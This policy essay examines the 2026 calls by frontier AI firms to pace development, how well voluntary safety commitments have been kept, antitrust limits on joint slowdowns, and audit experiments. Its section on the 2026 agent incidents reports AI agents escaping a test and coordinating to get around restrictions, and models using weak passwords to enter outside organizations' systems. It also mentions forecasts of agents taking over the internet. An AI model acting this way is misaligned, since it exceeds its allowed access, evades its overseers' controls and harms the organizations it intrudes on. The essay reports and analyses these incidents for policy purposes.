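Several announcements came before the employees' statement. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies.

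A week later, employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It points out that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

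*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, gives a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Employees presumably found it easiest to sign where their chief executive already had.

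The signatories wanted different things. In their comments on the site, an Anthropic employee called for binding regulation immediately, and an OpenAI researcher thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Others signed with reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how any government might use AI, but thought officials needed to understand what was coming. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a researched plan to a panicked one. Dean Ball had criticized SB 1047, co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, and has since joined OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but said it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

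The careful wording made such a broad coalition possible but also drew criticism. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement about it with the prospect of better commutes. Zvi agreed that the statement was too soft but thought a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures. Given this wording, the number of signatures shows support for preparing to slow down but is much weaker evidence of support for any particular rule.

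### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* argued against slowing down, because if companies in democracies slowed their work, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

In June Amodei called for much stronger rules but not yet for a slower pace. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not tell what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have missed them and wasted everyone's time. The essay cites the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic had therefore supported disclosure laws, which would produce evidence for better rules later. Amodei now thought Mythos had provided that evidence.

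The essay compares frontier models with aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would need independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei, whose company was in court with the Pentagon, also wanted protection against "political favoritism". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

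In a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate until safety research caught up. A few days later Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The OpenAI incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents that misbehaved as badly could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

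He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, which would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

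Amodei still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from them. Current models show many of the faults that researchers want to fix, so he thought a delay of even a year or two could now reduce the danger greatly. This is a good answer to the old LessWrong objection that a delay achieves nothing by itself. A supporter of the 2023 pause could reply that governments might have used the time to build the capacity they now lack.

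The essay proposes dealing with China partly through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, so that democracies could slow down and still stay ahead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends if the trailing side becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not if its chips are cut off. The column also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but a data center training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

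Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) instead points out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the agents' usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei does not explain how he got from that incident to a takeover of the internet within a year. This is a fair criticism of his forecast, but his other reason, the speed of progress, does not depend on it.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier generally. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argues that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules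 should not protect a careless company from lawsuits.

### How competitors and politicians responded

Altman agreed with the September essay within hours and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. He also welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has proposed an industry standards body, thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

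Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", while Vice President JD Vance was cautious. House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Aircraft makers did lobby for safety rules in the 1920s, although they expected the rules to bring in customers. At the end of the month Trump signed the voluntary accord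 with six AI companies.

Congress was more divided than the White House. Democrats held briefings and called for stronger action, while Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hacking incident. Members of both parties agreed that some safeguards were needed but doubted they could pass any. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but little came of it. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it had not managed to pass a budget.

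By then, state legislators were asking companies to coordinate while Amodei was asking the federal government to make coordination possible, and the president suspected a plot. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's fallback proposal that companies set standards voluntarily while legislation slowly advances.

### Alarm, advantage or cover

People have explained the companies' appeals for regulation in three main ways. The executives may be sincerely alarmed, they may want rules that protect large companies from newcomers, or they may want rules that let them be careful without losing ground to rivals.

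Suspicion of self-interest predates the September essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. The article also cites a critic who believed the employees were sincere but thought the company still profited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve.

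Il Foglio compares the proposal for mandatory evaluators with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The paper suggests that Amodei fits both roles. It also argues that American companies would not spend $5.3 billion a year on federal lobbying if they only wanted fewer rules. But that figure covers every industry and includes lobbying for contracts and tax breaks, and most of the large AI companies did want fewer rules in 2024 and 2025. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that open models, which may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, would be harmed most.

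An executive can want the cover of a rule without caring about safety. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test fully, each earns 3 without a rule and 6 if a rule makes both test. A purely selfish executive would ask for that rule, and so would a frightened one, which makes it hard to separate sincerity from a wish for cover.

The three explanations do lead to different expectations:

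| Evidence | Sincere alarm | Protection from newcomers | Cover against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive precautions while competitors stay free | Takes some | Avoids them | Avoids them |
| Who has to comply | Anyone whose model is dangerous | Small companies as well as large | Close competitors above all |
| A strict rule that costs the company most | Accepts it | Opposes it | Accepts it if competitors are bound too |
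| Private lobbying | Matches public statements | Seeks barriers to entry | Seeks equal duties for competitors |

Anthropic's record on expensive precautions is mixed. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists conduct that seems at odds with the company's warnings, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to remove from its safety framework the promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered with counterexamples, including the delayed release of Mythos, the refusal to sell to Chinese companies and the clash with the Pentagon. Zvi accepts that these cost a lot of money but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. We would expect a company that wanted cover to drop the promise to stop alone, but someone sincerely alarmed might also drop it, thinking that stopping alone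 would only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

The proposals' scope gives limited support to the charge that they protect incumbents. The rules in the June essay would apply only to models above a computing threshold, which would exempt most start-ups. They would still burden a well-funded newcomer, and developers of open models could not meet the requirement to reverse a release. A speed limit might also preserve the current ranking of companies, which would benefit the leaders.

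Private lobbying could be the most revealing evidence, but little of it becomes public. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei's November essay then opposed broad limits on the states. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the company may have been willing to accept broader limits on them in private than it would defend in public.

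OpenAI's case is harder to judge because Altman asked for licensing in 2023, called prior approval disastrous in 2025 and supported pacing in 2026. He has also said it was unacceptable to run something like a 10 percent risk of killing everybody by 2030, and has postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, calling 2026 an ill-advised moment. Delaying a listing is expensive, so it is stronger evidence of his views than a post agreeing with a competitor, although a company can have several reasons for waiting.

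Sincere alarm and a wish for cover together explain the 2026 appeals better than a wish for protection from newcomers does. Self-interest probably still affects which rules each company prefers. The companies' response to a federal bill with enforceable limits on their own training would be a much stronger test of their motives, especially if their proposed amendments became public.

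## How well companies have kept voluntary commitments

How well a company keeps its promises is another sign of how seriously it takes safety, and is relevant to whether governments need to write rules at all. Frontier AI developers have made three main sets of voluntary commitments to governments since 2023, and outside researchers have done most of the checking on whether they kept them.

### The three sets of promises

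In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and have outside experts do the same
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
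- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label audio and images that their models generate
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate
- study AI's risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

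Sixteen companies signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later grew to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company agreed to set thresholds above which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks. The Seoul set was the only one of the three that committed companies to stopping, although each company chose its own thresholds.

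The third set of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it along with President Trump, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control.

The first layer is the company's own monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the earlier example of a model that becomes good at hacking halfway through training, this layer should alert the engineers to the new ability.

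The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and makes sure any problems are fixed. It would check whether the engineers found the hacking ability through a test or by luck. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the engineers, the internal team and the outside auditor, so that directors hear about the problem even if executives would rather launch.

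The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by involving auditors and directors. But the terms that Republic World quotes set no deadline for involving them, no penalty for failing to, and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. They also do not require a company to delay a model if an auditor objects. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint an auditor and that the accord prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does say that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

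It is too early to score the accord, but researchers have studied the other two sets in some detail.

### Conduct under the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for each question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

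OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Labeling generated content | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | 55% |
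| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% |

OpenAI lost five points for lack of public evidence that it had a program to detect insider threats, that it reported its model's limitations and appropriate uses, that it empowered its trust and safety team, and that it helped citizens understand the technology. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average score was 53 percent.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The average score was 17 percent if Palantir received nothing, as the paper's text states, or 23 percent if it received full marks, as the table shows. Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, so a zero may reflect discretion more than negligence. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two points out of three, which suggests that others could disclose more without making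 theft easier.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Several companies got full marks for labeling audio and images because they made no models that generate either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them market those models. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing nonpublic information with the government, through their agreements with CAISI.

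The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that already cared about safety may have been the most willing to join the group and sign early. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a report after six months, partly so the public can see what the companies did differently.

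### The quality of safety frameworks

By late 2025, twelve of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight that had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts six, leaving out IBM and Samsung.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and firm promises ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, which is the average of its scores in four equally weighted groups of criteria: 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analyzing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for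 governance. Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 percent, and the median was 18.

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area, since 10 of the 12 companies scored below 22 percent on it. Few frameworks state how much risk the company will accept in terms that an outsider could check. Many use words such as "severe" without specifying how many deaths or how much damage that means. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Stelling and colleagues also scored every company at 10 percent or lower on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet.

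These percentages measure the quality of written promises, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not mean that it kept a third of them. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. A company that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score only 54 percent, but that is three times the median, and AI companies have already put each of those answers in writing. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

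### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both companies' promises and their conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A (4 points) to F (0 points), using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important, and not every expert graded every area.

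Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Its grades were C+ for risk assessment, B− for current harms, B− for its safety framework, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for sharing information. Those letters average 2.55 points, slightly below the published score, presumably because the institute averaged the reviewers' grades before rounding them to letters. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) followed. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral, the leading European developer, came last with 0.33.

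Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine got an F. Anthropic's letter grades in the other areas average 2.8. The reviewers also found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help someone do harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

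The institute campaigns for stronger regulation, and some of its indicators reflect its own views. For example, companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's survey. Its panel includes the founders of two advocacy groups. A panel of venture capitalists would probably have been more generous. Still, the leading companies are mostly the same as in the other studies, which used quite different methods:

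| Study | What it scores | Highest | Lowest | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% | Protecting model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues | How strong and specific safety frameworks are | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Risk analysis |
| Future of Life Institute | Promises, tests, harms and governance | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F | Existential safety |

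The order below the top two depends on what each study measured. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the wording of its framework but much lower in the other two studies.

All three depend on what companies choose to publish, although the Future of Life Institute also uses press reports and its survey. A careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one that describes its practices well. The institute says it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. An inspector with the right to enter companies and examine their practices would avoid most of these problems.

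### Late reports and weaker promises

Outsiders can see some failures because the company promised to publish something and did not. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This reason was at least arguable under the White House wording, which covers only models more powerful than the company's best. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework committed it to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them.

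xAI's case also shows how easily a company can move a threshold. Its draft framework named specific levels of dangerous capability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's levels for hacking. The final framework, released in August, did not include them.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have learned of each change. Companies clearly announced about 36 percent of the important changes. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the topic without saying what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 30 percent. Companies were less likely to clearly announce changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened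 them.

The 75 percent figure probably overstates the decline somewhat, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if a revision strengthened it in one way and weakened it in another. Small changes also count as much as large ones. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the documents independently. This is awkward because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. Anthropic does well on openness because it has published a marked-up copy of its main framework with every revision since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

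The most important retreat has been from promises to halt development or deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in 9 of 12 frameworks and for halting development in 8. But by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's framework now treats a pause as something to consider in light of what competitors are doing. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

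The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so these revisions are hard to reconcile with it. Strictly, though, a company would break the Seoul promise only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it had itself judged intolerable, and none has said it did so. The companies can also reasonably answer that whoever stops alone loses out, as in the two-company game, but they knew about their competitors when they signed.

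Nobody outside a company can stop it from making such changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. California and the EU have since added some duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to send each update to the EU AI Office. Zhu argues that these duties don't address the main problem, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing every change.

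SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines give the promises some force, but they may also encourage companies to promise less, since companies decide what their frameworks contain.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had entered outside computer systems without permission during research or security tests. The first three made their announcements within about two weeks of one another:

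| Company | Announced | How the models got online | What they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Agents found an unknown flaw and escaped the test | Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code |
| Anthropic | July 30 | A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company | Systems of three unnamed organizations |
| Meta | August 5 | A configuration error by Irregular | Systems of one unnamed company |

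OpenAI's case was the most serious. The breach of Hugging Face lasted from July 8 to July 13 and involved roughly 700 agents, which coordinated to get around their restrictions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted earlier to warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI announced the breach eight days after it ended, but the full extent emerged much more slowly. By late September, the company had notified more than 100 organizations whose systems its models might have affected, and it expected to notify more.

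Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to escape it, but they then used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords to gain unauthorised access. Meta disclosed its incident after The Information reported it. Meta had learned of the incident from its outside tester, according to Maundrill (2026) in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google also traced its case to a misconfigured test environment connected to the internet, Tom's Guide reports.

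No law clearly required any of these announcements. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but most of its definition of such incidents depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. One part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That part might apply to OpenAI's agents, though lawyers could dispute much of its wording, and it fits Anthropic's and Meta's cases less well. Even when the duty applies, the developer reports to a state office in confidence.

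The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but it too defines such incidents mainly by deaths, major damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Ordinary data breach laws mostly put duties on the organization whose data leaked, which here would be the victim.

The public learned of these incidents largely because the companies chose to report them, which counts in favor of voluntary disclosure. The companies also had practical reasons to come forward, since a victim might find the intrusion and announce it first. Neither Anthropic nor Meta named the organizations whose systems its models had entered, so outsiders cannot easily check their accounts. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, which suggests they did not want to rely on the company's account alone.

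The incidents also revealed a gap in the promises. Companies had committed to test whether models could hack, but here the tests themselves caused the harm. The accord's clause about models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" addresses this directly, but a clause about how securely companies and their contractors run such tests would have been more useful.

### What happened in the chemical industry

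Chemical makers also made voluntary commitments after a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In the late 1980s, their main American trade association started Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. For about its first decade, the program had no outside audits, and the association did not expel companies that ignored the codes.

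In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care program improved their environmental performance faster than other firms. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file every year, covering about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each factory's releases with what was normal for its size and industry.

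The program's members started out dirtier than nonmembers and did not improve faster. In some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a poor performer can join, benefit from the program's good name and change little. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared similar factories up to 2001 and found that members ended up with about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than nonmembers. The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s.

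The comparison with AI is imperfect. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, and a small one could escape notice, whereas journalists and researchers watch every release from OpenAI or Google. The accord also provides for auditors from the start. Responsible Care may also have pushed nonmembers to improve, which comparing members with nonmembers would miss.

King and Lenox could do their study only because a law Congress passed in 1986 required factories to report their emissions. Members and nonmembers had to report the same kinds of figures, whether or not they were flattering. Nobody has such figures for AI companies, so researchers who score the companies have to count documents instead. A law requiring every frontier developer to report the same kinds of facts about tests and incidents would make voluntary promises much easier to judge, even if it regulated nothing else.

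### The case for voluntary commitments

Even so, companies test their models more and publish more than they did before 2023. No frontier developer had published a safety framework at the start of that year, and 12 companies had done so by late 2025. Reports on new models now routinely describe tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons and hacking. Anthropic has published a page that matches each of its promises with what it has done, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

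The commitments probably deserve only part of the credit for companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. But legislators borrowed the idea of a safety framework from the companies, and they would have had a harder time requiring a kind of document that did not exist yet.

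Companies can also update voluntary commitments quickly. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misaligned models and internal use to its framework without waiting for legislation. The accord's clause about hacking came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and few statutes are passed that fast. This flexibility is an advantage when models change so rapidly, but it also lets companies drop commitments, and Zhu's figures suggest that they do that more often.

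Defenders can also point out that a voluntary promise may have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated breaking a privacy policy as one. In 2012 it finalized a settlement with Facebook over privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A company that told customers it tested every model for dangerous abilities but skipped the tests could face a similar case.

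The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. That would be hard with a promise to "consider" a pause, or with one that the company had openly changed before acting. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it, as it did with Facebook. It would also need to find out that the tests had not happened, which again takes access or an employee willing to talk.

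### Why antitrust law limits a joint slowdown

If companies drop their promises to pause because competitors might not stop, they could all agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models, or to cap the computing power they use for training, would look much like an agreement to limit production.

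Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that an industry cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed with one another to slow down for safety would be making nearly the same claim.

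Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to go slowly, because such an agreement can protect an industry from having to improve. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled the same year. If AI companies could decide among themselves how fast to move, customers would have no way of knowing whether the companies had chosen the pace for safety or for profit.

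Some forms of cooperation avoid this problem. Competitors can usually write safety standards together if the process is fair and they don't use it to fix prices or exclude rivals. Each company can also invite outside evaluators on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. So Altman was right that much safety work can proceed without an antitrust exemption, though companies would probably need one to agree on a shared speed limit, as Amodei said.

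President Trump's signature on the accord does not exempt the companies' regular meetings from antitrust law. Even if his Justice Department took no action, state attorneys general and customers could sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can firmly protect the companies, as it partly did for joint research in 1984. Companies can, however, legally lobby together for a statute that would slow them all down.

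## Field experiments on inspections and audits

The accord of September 2026 relies partly on outside auditors and lets each company hire its own. Nobody has tested that arrangement by randomly assigning AI companies to auditors or regulators, but economists have run such experiments on polluting factories and dangerous workplaces. Random assignment matters because companies that volunteer for scrutiny may differ from those that avoid it, as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did. When a lottery decides which factories get extra scrutiny, a large later difference between the two groups probably comes from the scrutiny.

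### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

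Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants. They picked 233 of the plants at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
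- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers re-checked a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors.

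At the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, were over the legal limit. The re-checks put the figure at 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant appears to obey the law without seeming suspiciously clean. The study's estimates for all pollutants together imply these figures:

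| Readings over the legal limit | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row is approximate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. In the earlier example of two AI companies deciding whether to cut their testing short, a regulator that learns of 35 percent of violations needs a fine of nearly 6 to deter cheating, while one that learns of 86 percent needs a fine of a little over 2.

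In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

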